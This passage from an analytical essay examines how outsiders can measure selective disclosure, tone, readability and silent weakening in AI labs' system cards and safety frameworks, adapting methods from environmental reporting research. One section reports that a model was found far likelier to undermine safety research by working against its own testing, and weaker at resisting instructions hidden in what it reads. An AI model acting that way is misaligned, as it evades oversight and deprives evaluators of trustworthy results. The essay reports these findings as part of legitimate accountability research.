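Both hypotheses held in the thesis and again in the 2010 article. In the thesis, each additional concern was associated with a 0.36-point higher optimism score, after Cho controlled for company size and industry. A company with five concerns would therefore score about 1.8 points, or three quarters of a standard deviation, higher than one with none. Certainty scores were 0.42 points lower for each additional concern, but this result was weaker. Performance, size and industry together explained less than 2% of the variation in certainty, compared with about 9% for optimism. Because most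 of the variation in optimism is unexplained, an optimistic text is poor evidence that a company pollutes.

### Conflicting evidence on tone

*Watch that tone* (Fisher, van Staden and Richards, 2019) also used DICTION, but found little evidence that companies used tone to obscure their performance. It compared several kinds of narrative within companies' annual reports and separate sustainability reports. The type of document explained tone better than anything else tested, which suggests that each type has its own conventions. *Tone and the Accounting Narrative* (Fisher, van Staden and Richards, 2018) pointed out that writers can use tone to inform readers as well as to influence them.

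Some studies have even found that better performers write more positively. *CSR Performance, Disclosure Tone, and Cost of Capital* (Minuth and Pronobis, 2025) used 2,002 annual observations of large European companies from 2009 to 2022. Companies with better sustainability ratings used more positive words and fewer negative ones, which would be natural if they had more good news. There was no significant pattern among weaker performers. When environmental and social ratings were considered separately, neither was significantly related to tone.

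In Du and Yu's study, a company whose report became more positive tended to have a better rating a year later, though not two years later. The effect was again small, with the expected rating rising by about 0.008 if positive words rose by one percentage point relative to negative ones. Investors also responded a little. Du and Yu calculated that a large shift towards a positive tone could add $127 million, or about 0.2%, to the value of the average company in their sample, which was worth $56.3 billion.

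These results and those of the 2010 study could both be right. Cho, Roberts and Patten compared different companies in the same year, while Du and Yu compared each company with itself a year earlier. A heavy polluter could sound more cheerful than cleaner companies every year and still become more cheerful just before its performance improves. This difference in method does not explain the European findings, because Minuth and Pronobis also compared companies with each other. Their result might instead be due to their using a different list of words, or to their studying sustainability reports, where companies have more freedom than in a 10-K.

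Tone can also change for reasons unconnected with performance. *The Verbal Tone in Mandatory Environmental Disclosures* reports that certainty scores rose after the SEC issued guidance in 2010 on what companies should disclose, both in environmentally sensitive industries and in others. Vettenranta describes a study by Ralf Barkemeyer and colleagues of chief executives' letters in 548 reports from 2001 to 2010. The letters in sustainability reports became more optimistic over the decade, as impression management would predict, but they also became easier to read, which the obfuscation hypothesis would not predict.

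Studies of AI labs should therefore compare documents of the same type, because a launch post will usually be more upbeat than a system card, whoever publishes it. They also need to change the word lists. Du and Yu used a list designed for financial reports, and the words it most often marked as negative in their sample included "prevention", "hazardous" and "incidents". If a lab wrote that its prevention work had reduced hazardous incidents, the list would count three negative words in a piece of good news. A lab could also improve its tone score by leaving out its chapter on misuse.

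### Complex subjects and obscure writing

Efretuei and Hussainey conclude that the main challenge in using the Fog index is distinguishing a complicated business from an obscure text. Robert Bloomfield observed in 2008 that bad news may be harder to describe. A lab can report in a few words that its model passed a test, but if the model failed, the lab may have to explain when it failed, how serious the failure was and what might have caused it.

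The vocabulary of AI safety makes this problem worse, because words such as "evaluation", "capability", "biological" and "cybersecurity" count as difficult. Each additional difficult word per 100 words raises the Fog score by 0.4. If one lab writes "evaluation" five times per 100 words and another writes "test", the first will score two points higher, although neither word would confuse a reader of system cards. Du and Yu reduced this problem by measuring changes from year to year, since a company's standard terms should stay much the same. This would work less well for AI labs, because a new card may cover a risk that the previous one did not mention.

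In 2018 Brian Bushee, Ian Gow and Daniel Taylor published a method for separating complex language that reflects a complex business from language meant to obscure. They used conference calls, in which executives present their quarterly results and answer questions from financial analysts. Analysts have little reason to be obscure, so if their language is complex, the business probably is too. The researchers used the analysts' language to estimate how complex the executives' language should be, and treated the rest as obfuscation. For example, if executives are expected to score 15 on the Fog index but score 18, the estimated obfuscation is three points.

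They found that investors had more equal access to information about the company when more of the complexity was of the expected kind, and less equal access when more of it was excess. So complex language can inform or obscure, and a single Fog score doesn't distinguish between them.

A researcher could adapt this method to AI by comparing a lab's account of test results with an outsider's account of the same results. One candidate is METR's capability report in the system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. If Anthropic's account of a test is much harder to read than METR's, the difficulty of the subject probably isn't the only reason. But METR's staff have their own writing habits and may borrow a lab's terms, and there are few such pairs of texts to compare.

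### When hedging is honest

Cho, Roberts and Patten found that less certain language went with worse performance. In a safety report, such language may only mean that the writer understands the limits of the tests. Suppose a lab tries 100 attacks on a model's safeguards and none succeeds. The true success rate could be as high as 3%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance (0.97 to the power of 100) that all 100 attacks would fail. A careful writer would report that no attack worked, but that the success rate could be up to about 3%. DICTION would subtract points for the numbers in that sentence, so it would score lower on certainty than "Our safeguards always work", a claim the evidence would not support.

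A hedge can itself report bad news. Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it was finding a capability threshold harder to rule out was more informative than a more confident sentence would have been, because it told readers that the company's tests could no longer give a clear answer.

Hedged commitments deserve more suspicion than hedged findings. If a lab writes that it "may delay release where appropriate", it can release the model on schedule without breaking its word. Researchers who code safety documents should therefore count hedges in findings separately from hedges in commitments. An unexplained hedge in a finding can more easily hide a poor result, so they could also record whether the writer gives a reason for the doubt, such as a small sample or a test that has become too easy for the model.

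### Does length help or hide?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret a report's length. Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald recommended file size as a measure of how hard a financial filing is to read, because a longer document takes more work. Du and Yu rejected this measure for sustainability reports, where companies decide how much to disclose and a longer report may contain more information. They cite Nazari and colleagues, who found that companies with better social performance published longer reports. But Melloni, Caglio and Perego found that companies with weak financial results published longer integrated reports.

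AI labs' documents show why both views are plausible. Anthropic might have left its admission about the bioweapon filters out of a much shorter risk report, but readers could also miss it in the 186-page one. Google DeepMind's single paragraph on the limitations of Gemini 3.7 Flash is quick to read, but only because the details are in another card.

Page counts are also a crude measure because they depend on layout, charts and appendices. Counting the words on each topic would be more useful. A card might double in length because the lab added results on coding and mathematics, while the part on safeguards stayed the same.

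### Studies of AI labs' language

Only a few researchers have systematically studied the language of AI labs. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) analysed how OpenAI used words such as "ethics", "safety" and "alignment" between December 2015 and July 2025. They collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website and reviewed 180 publications that it wrote or co-wrote. They counted keywords and closely read the documents that mentioned ethics.

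"Ethics" and related words appeared in only 16 of the web articles (3.8%), and 11 of those used them once. The article with the most mentions announced a new chief compliance officer, whose previous job title had included the word. In 2024, the peak year, the web articles contained 7 mentions of ethics, 386 of risk and 687 of safety. Only 7 of the 52 research articles that OpenAI had tagged "Ethics & Safety" used the word "ethics" in the text.

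The study gives good evidence about which words OpenAI used in public and for which audiences. Ethics came up in 17.2% of the publications, more than four times the rate in web articles, and two of the three publications that mentioned it most had outside co-authors. This fits Fisher and colleagues' finding that language depends heavily on the type of document.

The evidence for a change over time is weaker. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI increasingly leaves out the vocabulary of ethics, but annual mentions of it on OpenAI's website rose from two in 2019 to seven in 2024. Both numbers are too small to establish a trend. The counts are also not adjusted for how much OpenAI published, so some of the growth in mentions of "safety" and "risk" may just reflect more text.

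Keyword counts can also mislead when a word has several meanings. "Policy" appeared 143 times in the 2017 web articles, far more often than in the years before and after. In that period it was mostly a technical term for the rule an AI system uses to choose its actions. Wilfley and colleagues noticed this by looking at the phrases around the word.

They also conclude that their results show significant "ethics washing", which usually means using talk of ethics to cover for a lack of real constraints. OpenAI is an unusual example because it hardly ever mentions ethics. They argue that talk of "safety" now provides the cover, and that it directs attention to technical risks and away from questions of justice. That may be true, but the study doesn't measure OpenAI's conduct. How often a lab uses the word "ethics" doesn't show what it does, since it can test its models for discrimination without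 calling the work ethics, or use the word often while doing very little.

In *Coordinating Meaning with AI System Cards*, Cyrek (2026) sorted the content of selected system cards from 2023 to 2025 into themes. Cyrek found that the developers had come to share a vocabulary of risk that prioritized catastrophes and left out wider harms to society, such as the erosion of critical thinking. Cyrek also argues that developers use scientific conventions and benchmark tests as a shield while they try to win readers' trust.

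This kind of study can identify what a group of cards has in common, including subjects that all the developers neglect. It can't show how common a theme is across the industry, because Cyrek chose the cards for their relevance instead of sampling them at random. It also can't establish that developers adopted the scientific style to protect themselves. That style is the normal way to report a test, so a lab with nothing to hide would probably write in much the same way.

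## How can outsiders detect what a safety report leaves out?

Measures of charts, readability and tone apply only to what a lab has published, so a lab could do well on all of them by leaving out its worst results. If a system card covers cyberattacks, bias and privacy in plain, sober prose but has no section on biological weapons, a reader will notice the gap only if they expected that section. To find omissions, a researcher needs a list of what the lab could have reported, and the results depend heavily on how the list is drawn up.

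Selective disclosure means revealing favourable or harmless indicators while leaving out those that matter more. A report can be short without being selective in this sense, as when a company publishes only its three worst figures. Environmental researchers have detected selective disclosure by weighting each missing item according to the damage it represents, and by collecting bad news about a company and checking whether the company reported it.

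### Weighting the missing items

Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, studied 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. They scored each company with a simple subtraction:

Selective disclosure = share of relevant indicators disclosed − share of environmental damage disclosed

Marquis and Toffel explain the calculation in an earlier manuscript of the study. They bought their data from Trucost, which estimates the environmental impact of businesses. Trucost splits a company's revenue among 464 industries and uses national pollution registers to estimate which pollutants and resources are relevant, and in what quantities. It then converts the quantities into money, for example by counting $31 of damage for each ton of greenhouse gas. A company gets credit for an indicator only if it publishes a worldwide figure. It gets none for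 admitting that it releases arsenic into rivers if it doesn't give the amount.

The score is the share of relevant indicators a company discloses minus the share of its damage that those indicators account for, so it is positive when a report looks more thorough than it is. If a railway company publishes figures for 22 of its 27 relevant indicators (81%), and those 22 account for only 51% of the damage it causes, it scores 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. The score can also be negative. If a company's two relevant indicators are greenhouse gases, which do $300,000 of damage, and arsenic, which does $700,000, it scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 for disclosing only the gases and 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 for disclosing only the arsenic.

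A score of 0 is ambiguous because a company gets it for disclosing either everything or nothing. Marquis and Toffel repeated their analysis without the companies that disclosed nothing and got nearly identical results. Anyone who uses the measure on a few AI labs should still report the two shares alongside the score.

The average score was −0.10, so companies tended to disclose their more damaging indicators slightly more fully than the rest. Heavy polluters were less selective than cleaner companies, although voluntary disclosure theory predicts that they would be the most selective because they have the most to hide. A company one standard deviation worse on environmental damage scored about 0.10 lower, nearly half a standard deviation of the scores.

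Marquis and colleagues attribute heavy polluters' fuller disclosure to scrutiny. Campaigners and journalists watch these companies closely, and a company caught misleading the public can lose its reputation. The link between pollution and fuller disclosure was stronger in countries with more environmental groups per head or stronger civil liberties. Neither factor had a significant effect on the average company, so scrutiny seems to have mattered mainly for heavy polluters. Companies also disclosed less selectively if they were listed on a foreign stock exchange or headquartered in a country with more international connections.

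The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the researchers measured conditions that make scrutiny likely rather than scrutiny itself. The damage figures are estimates based on revenue and industry, so a company with unusually clean factories could look as harmful as a dirtier rival of the same size. A cement maker that reports only its greenhouse gases scores well below zero, because those gases cause most of the industry's damage. Some heavy polluters may have scored well simply because reporting carbon emissions was becoming routine, although the researchers controlled for industry and for whether a country had ratified the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

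### Why nobody agrees on the weights for AI

The same subtraction works for a system card. Suppose experts list and weight ten risk areas, and a lab reports on eight of them. If the two missing areas carry 60% of the total weight, the lab has covered 80% of the areas but only 40% of the weight, and the gap is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If all ten areas carry equal weight, the gap is 0.

Trucost could take its weights from research on the cost of pollution, but AI risks have no comparable set of prices. Some harms are already happening and can be counted. Others, such as an engineered pandemic, would be hugely destructive, and their weight depends on a guess about a very small probability. If one expert puts the yearly chance at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, their weights will differ by a factor of 100 even if they agree on everything else. People also disagree about values. Cyrek's complaint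 that system cards prioritise catastrophes over wider harms to society is partly about weights. The right weights also vary between products, since biological risk matters much less for an image generator than for a model that can plan laboratory work.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scores AI documentation out of 100 points and gives 20 of them to what it calls critical risks. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons get 5 points, cyber risk 5, harmful manipulation 4, child safety 4 and privacy 2. A model card that leaves out the weapons and cyber risks covers 60% of these areas and 50% of their weight, so the gap between the two shares is 0.1. A researcher who gave those two areas 80% of the weight would calculate a gap of 0.4 for the same card.

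A researcher can often reach a conclusion without exact weights. The gap equals the omitted share of the weight minus the omitted share of the areas, which in the example with ten areas is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. It is therefore positive whenever the two missing areas together carry more than 20% of the weight. Experts who disagree about whether the figure is 30% or 90% might still agree that it is above 20%. A researcher can also publish the gap under several sets of weights and draw a conclusion only if it has the same sign under all of them.

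### Checking reports against the news

Another approach, called a counter-account, uses no weights. *Sustainability reports as simulacra?* (Boiral, 2013) compared 23 sustainability reports for 2007 from energy and mining companies with news of events that reflected badly on those companies. All the reports had an A or A+, the highest grades under the guidelines of the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which require companies to report negative impacts as well as positive ones.

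Boiral and four other researchers searched newspapers, databases, government documents and campaign groups' websites. They included an event only if it was significant, happened in 2007, concerned a subject the GRI guidelines cover, and appeared with specific facts in at least two independent sources. They found 116 such events, including spills, lawsuits and conflicts with local residents.

The companies clearly reported only 10% of the problems. They left out 54% entirely and gave such incomplete or distorted accounts of the other 36% that readers could hardly recognise them. BP, one of the more candid companies, stated that it had paid a $12 million fine in Alaska. The European Commission was investigating the German energy company RWE on suspicion of illegally shutting competitors out of a regional gas market. In its report, RWE stressed its commitment to fair competition and mentioned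 only that the Commission was "demanding" that independent companies run the distribution networks. The mining company Teck Cominco described its environmental efforts at the Red Dog mine in Alaska but did not explicitly mention that neighbouring residents had announced plans to sue over more than 770 violations of environmental rules.

High grades were therefore a poor guide to candour. One reason may be that companies overstated how far they had followed the guidelines. Baker's *That companies are making false sustainability claims isn't the scandal* describes research from Vienna in which 86% of companies said they had disclosed the main workforce indicators, but only 11% fully met the requirements. A coder who counts an indicator as disclosed because the report contains the right heading would also overstate compliance.

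The rate may be lower than 90% in other industries, because Boiral chose two with serious environmental problems. Some of the events were accusations that might have been unfounded, though Boiral argues that the guidelines required companies to respond to them anyway. Because Boiral chose a past year so that later investigations would be available, companies may not have known about some of the findings when they wrote their reports. A counter-account can also only find omissions that somebody outside the company has already discovered, so a small company that attracts no journalists could conceal much more and look better.

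Researchers could do the same for AI labs by collecting documented failures of a lab's models and checking whether its next system card mentions them. They would need to count only failures that became public before the lab published the card. They would also need a rule for deciding which failures are significant, because users post examples of chatbots misbehaving every day and no card could cover them all. They could base this rule on the lab's own safety framework. If a lab has named cyberattacks as a severe risk, it can't easily argue that a well-documented cyberattack carried out with its model was too minor to mention.

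### What checklists find in AI disclosures

Most studies of omissions in AI disclosures use an unweighted checklist. The best known is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores the developers of large general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reported an average score of 40.69 for 13 companies, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

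In 2025 the researchers added new subjects to the indicators and made several existing indicators harder to satisfy, so the fall from 58 does not mean that companies withdrew a third of what they had disclosed. The researchers also scored four companies for the first time, and all four did badly: Alibaba scored 26, DeepSeek 32, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop.

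Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's web page for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report on their own practices, down from 74% the year before. In 2024, companies had used these reports to disclose previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, so a company that stopped taking part could lose points without removing anything from its website. The researchers wrote the first drafts of the 2025 reports for Anthropic and Mistral, which had both written their own the year before. Anthropic's score fell by 5 points and Mistral's by 37.

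Even so, seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse, and some did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions from training its model in 2024, but none of these in 2025. Those omissions are better evidence of a retreat than a change in the average score, which covered different companies and different questions each year.

The index covers much more than safety, including where training data came from and how much energy a company used. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a company's models are safe, or even that its safety reporting is good. Scorecards with different priorities can give the same company opposite ratings. Mamirov and colleagues, who gave 45% of their points to safety evaluations and critical risks, scored xAI at about 80%, among their highest scores. They also used a different method, in which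 three language models voted on documents found by automated search, so the weights may not explain the whole disagreement.

Totals can also hide omissions, because a developer can add one disclosure and drop another. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, applied 24 of the index's indicators, all about how developers trained the base model, to the documentation of 41 open models. In 24 comparisons of successive releases within ten model families, developers gained credit for an indicator 28 times and lost it 38 times. The second and third versions of OLMo, an open-source model, both scored 17 out of 24, but the developers had added three disclosures, including the hardware they used, and dropped three others, including how much computing the final training run took.

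This comparison uses a developer's own previous disclosure as the list, so nobody can say that the items were impossible to report. It needs a rule for documents that refer readers to older ones. Islam and Zaman gave credit for old information only if the developer explicitly stated that it still applied. Under that rule, Google DeepMind could get credit for limitations of Gemini 3.7 Flash that it covered only in the earlier card. Links raise a similar question. *ES-Trace* (2026) scored 26 model cards on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing and also tested how much more information could be found by following the cards' references. On the cards themselves, developers concentrated on five aspects related to model and data governance and largely neglected six others, most of them social or labour issues.

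Some omissions stand out under almost any weighting of disclosure topics. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) reviews public documents for 14 popular image and video generators, which people can misuse to create child sexual abuse material. Among the generators with a model or system card, only OpenAI's Sora models had dedicated sections on the subject. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card. The researchers warned that missing documentation does not show that a company lacks safeguards.

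### Blank fields and confirmed absences

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, have especially large gaps in their safety documentation, although developers publish much more about what their agents can do. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded 45 fields of information for each of 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields, or 56%. Across all 1,350 fields they found nothing for 227, so information was missing for 92 of the 1,110 fields unrelated to safety, or about 8%.

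According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, developers had published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Staufer called the imbalance "a weaker form of safety washing". The label may fit companies that advertise an agent's abilities but say nothing about its tests. But the researchers counted only information about the agent itself, so a company could have published a long system card for the underlying model and still have left most of the agent's safety fields blank. Staufer replies that an agent's planning, tools and memory create risks that tests of the model alone will miss.

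The coders used three labels that are worth copying in other studies. "None found" meant they found no public information, "None" meant they had confirmed the thing did not exist, and "Not applicable" meant the question did not fit the agent. Many checklists give all three a zero. Separate labels remove some of the ambiguity that Dye saw in a company's silence. The researchers also gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries. Just under a quarter responded, but only four made substantive comments, so most of the blanks remained.

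### Claims without evidence

A lab can also mention a risk and leave out the evidence. A card might state that a model "resists most attempts at misuse" without saying how many attempts were made, who made them or how often they succeeded. Most checklists would still count misuse as covered.

In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated how well 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment were supported, using a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that tests language models. Mahule found 38.1% of the claims well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated, with about 42% in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

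The study measured whether readers could verify claims, not whether the claims were accurate, so an unsupported claim may still be true. It also combined developers' descriptions of their own models with reports from outside testers, so the overall percentages don't describe either group on its own. Readers can conclude little from this study, or from Chae and colleagues' survey of popular models, about the leading labs' much longer system cards.

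Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, looked at test results instead of claims. They combined public records covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and checked whether each result came with the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and maximum answer length. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the results. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. On average, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the settings and the developers' contained none.

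Labs may not have chosen to hide these settings. Reuel and colleagues drew on leaderboards and on software that converts test logs into a standard format. An outside tester's software may record the temperature automatically, while a lab may publish a table of scores and put the settings in a footnote that the conversion software doesn't read. Still, without the settings, a reader can't tell whether organisations that report different scores ran different tests or one of them made a mistake. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 52% of cases.

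The most relevant study for the leading labs comes from the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares Anthropic's June 2026 card with four of its earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these relied on Anthropic's internal tools, on large computing budgets or on settings unavailable to customers. They found similar practices at the other labs.

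Anthropic had also stopped disclosing some details about contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes the questions used to test it. But it still disclosed more than OpenAI or Google did on the subject. A researcher who compared the card only with Anthropic's earlier ones would have recorded an omission, while one who compared it only with rivals' cards would have praised it.

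The researchers' most serious criticism was that Anthropic published unfavorable results in the card but placed them quietly under a reassuring headline. The UK government's AI safety institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research by working against attempts to test it. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at blocking instructions hidden in the material it reads, and at handling users at risk of self-harm. The researchers described comparable declines in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 documentation.

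Anthropic would get full credit on a checklist here, because the results are in the card. Whether a headline is too reassuring is a matter of judgement, though independent coders could test it with Brennan, Guillamon-Saorin and Pierce's bias score. The CAISS researchers also criticised a safeguard that reduced a model's performance on certain advanced tasks without notice to the user. According to the card's changelog, Anthropic later replaced its safeguards on the development of advanced language models with one that switches to an Opus model.

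### When is it reasonable to withhold something?

Labs have good reasons to leave things out besides keeping weapons information out of the wrong hands. A description of an attack that still works could help people misuse the model. Publishing test questions can ruin a test, because later models may learn the answers during training. Mamirov and colleagues add that detailed documentation is expensive to produce and can reveal training methods or data sources to competitors.

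These reasons are all legitimate, but each covers only part of what a lab might want to withhold. The table gives examples of what a lab could still publish.

| Reason | What the lab might need to withhold | What it could usually still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Steps, recipes and model answers from a weapons test | That it ran the test, who graded it, and whether the model crossed the danger threshold |
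| Security | How a filter works, or an attack that still gets past it | How often attacks succeeded, with the details after it has fixed the flaw |
| Test contamination | The questions and answers | The subject, the number of questions, the scoring method and some retired questions |
| Trade secrets | Training methods and data suppliers | Results of safety tests that reveal nothing about how it built the model |

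A coder can split each risk area into parts and record whether the lab disclosed that it ran a test, how the test worked, what the result was and what the test questions were. If a lab cites security, its explanation is easy to accept when only the questions are missing, but accounts for much less of the omission when the lab doesn't even state whether it ran the test. The coder should also record whether the lab marked the gap and gave a reason for it, since readers can question a stated reason but may never notice an unmarked gap.

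Outsiders can also check whether a lab applies its reason for withholding results consistently. Suppose it publishes full cyberattack test results for three models that performed poorly, then withholds them for a fourth on security grounds. The lab may be concealing an unwelcome result, but the change could also be justified, because the results are most dangerous to publish when a model is good at hacking. The lab's reason would be more convincing if it had announced in advance which results it would withhold. A safety reason is harder to see when a company withholds ordinary energy figures that it published the year before, although it may have a commercial one.

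Comparing companies can also show that missing information could have been disclosed. In the 2025 transparency index, IBM disclosed information on six indicators that no other company did. But its rivals may have had more to lose by disclosing it. IBM sells mainly to businesses, and the companies that did so were consistently more open than the rest. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to aim for a high one. If so, some of their omissions reflect a lack of effort more than a wish to hide something.

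A company's other documents may also expose a gap. Chae and colleagues argue that selective disclosure is harder to sustain when a model card has to agree with the developer's usage policy and licence. For example, a lab's usage policy may ban a kind of misuse that its model card includes no test for. A coder can then ask why the lab didn't measure a risk it thought serious enough to ban.

When the coder can't tell whether a safety reason justifies an omission, calculating the gap both ways shows how much the doubt matters. In the earlier example, the lab left out two of ten risk areas, which together carried 60% of the weight. If those areas were biological weapons (40%) and loss of control over the model (20%), the lab might have given a public safety reason only for the first. If the coder rejects that reason, the gap is still 0.4. If the coder accepts it and removes biological weapons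 from the list, the lab has covered eight of nine areas (89%) and 40 of the remaining 60 points of weight (67%), so the gap falls to 0.22. The lab looks selective either way, but only someone who has seen the withheld evidence could tell which figure is more accurate.

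## Do labs tell readers when they weaken a safety commitment?

A lab can also leave things out when it revises a safety framework. These frameworks change often, and few readers compare versions line by line. Most rely on the changelog or the announcement, so a lab could drop a promise without many people noticing. Zhu set out to measure this with the silent revision rate, the share of material changes to a framework that the developer's own account of the revision does not identify.

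### Tracing the commitments

Zhu collected 43 framework files from twelve developers. Developers had replaced nine of these files without changing the version label. Seven developers had published more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, including those that appeared only in the later version.

A commitment is any statement that the developer will, aims to or may do something. Zhu counts a change to it as material if it alters at least one of six things:

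- what the commitment covers
- what triggers it
- who carries it out
- how firmly it binds the developer
- how much the developer will disclose
- what happens as a result

Replacing "will" with "may" is therefore a material change, but rewording a sentence without changing its strength is not. Deleting an item from a list is material if the list begins with "including", but not if it begins with "such as", which only introduces examples.

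The coder labels each material change as a strengthening, a weakening, a removal, an addition or a relocation. A change is a relocation if the commitment survives only in another document or in a set of non-binding recommendations. The coder then asks whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. The table gives an example of each answer.

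| Code | What changed | What the developer told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Meta replaced a rule against releasing "high" risk models with one that allows release if safeguards reduce the risk enough | The changelog states that the measure changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Partially announced | Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve | The changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not whether reviews became more or less frequent |
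| Silent | Anthropic dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards | Nothing |

### Calculating the rate

Zhu calculates the rate in two ways, depending on whether a partial announcement counts as silence:

Strict rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) / all material changes

Lenient rate = silent changes / all material changes

Google DeepMind made 27 material changes between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of its framework. It announced 14, partially announced 10 and did not mention 3. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes partially announced ones, was 13/27, or 0.48. The lenient rate, which includes only changes that were not mentioned, was 3/27, or 0.11. Both rates were the lowest of any pair of versions. Microsoft had the highest, at 0.86 strict and 0.62 lenient.

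Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account of the revision, and those eight pairs contained 392 material changes. Across all 392, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate was 30%. So for about a third of the changes, a reader would have learned roughly where to look but not what had changed.

The other four pairs belonged to xAI, which published no account of its revisions. Zhu gives no rate for these pairs, so the measure leaves out a developer that explains nothing. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the overall strict rate to about 71% and the lenient rate to about 43%.

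### Were the changes mostly weakenings?

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. This share excludes 173 new commitments. If every new commitment counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up just under half of all changes. Zhu also codes a change as a weakening if it strengthens a commitment in one respect and weakens it in another. Without these mixed changes, the share falls from 75% to 70%.

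The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts" on safety commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that xAI and Google DeepMind had made some commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. It adds that a developer may have learned that its original commitment was badly designed, and that its internal practice may not have changed with the text. Unless a developer explains each change, outsiders can't easily tell whether it fixed a flawed commitment or lowered its safety standards.

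Zhu found that developers were less open about weakening their commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 had the best overall rates but one of the widest gaps between the two kinds of change. The company fully announced eight of its ten strengthenings and none of its six weakenings.

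On the lenient measure, however, the gap almost disappears, with 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings silent. Developers were about equally likely to mention the subject of a change whether they had weakened or strengthened a commitment, but they were less likely to make the direction clear when they had weakened it.

The gap on the strict measure is statistically significant (p = 0.022), but the test treats changes from the same revision as independent. It is safer to compare weakenings with strengthenings within each revision. Weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions. If each revision were equally likely to show a gap in either direction, at least seven would show this one about 3.5% of the time. But in four of those seven revisions the developer had strengthened no more than four commitments, and in one of them 77% of weakenings were silent, against 75%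 of strengthenings.

### Two promises in OpenAI's framework

Two of Zhu's examples come from OpenAI. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases". The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has no such promise. Its closest clause commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators if OpenAI decides that a launch needs deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". None of the twelve items in the change log mentions the difference, so it is fair of Zhu to call this silent weakening.

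OpenAI disclosed that it had loosened some promises but not others. The Beta listed external access alongside independent audits of OpenAI's evaluations and regular safety drills, in which staff would rehearse for emergencies. In the change log, OpenAI said it was giving the drills a lower priority. It did not mention the audits there, although the second version has no firm promise of them either.

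The other example is a footnote in the second version about models that OpenAI makes by modifying an existing one, for instance through fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). If OpenAI has found that the original model falls below its "High" danger threshold, the modified model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to think it has become significantly more capable. The change log doesn't mention this exemption. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed the change when the framework came out and wrote that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Fortune, 2025). He was still glad overall that OpenAI had updated the document.

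The new footnote weakens the commitment, but by less than it may sound. The Beta required tests as often as needed to catch any "non-trivial" change in capability, so OpenAI could already skip them for a modified model that was barely different. The footnote raises the threshold from a non-trivial change to a significant one and makes taking no extra measures the default.

A related change is hard to code. In the Beta, OpenAI promised to test versions of a model that it had fine-tuned for a particular misuse, to find out the worst the model could do. In the second version, OpenAI makes this fine-tuning depend on how much access outsiders will have, and gives the release of a model's weights as an example of when to do it. In the change log, OpenAI promises "more detail" on how it will draw out a model's abilities, but does not mention that the fine-tuning had become conditional. Under Zhu's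 rules this looks like a partial announcement, though a reader who had relied on the log might reasonably call it silence.

### Which kind of account tells readers most?

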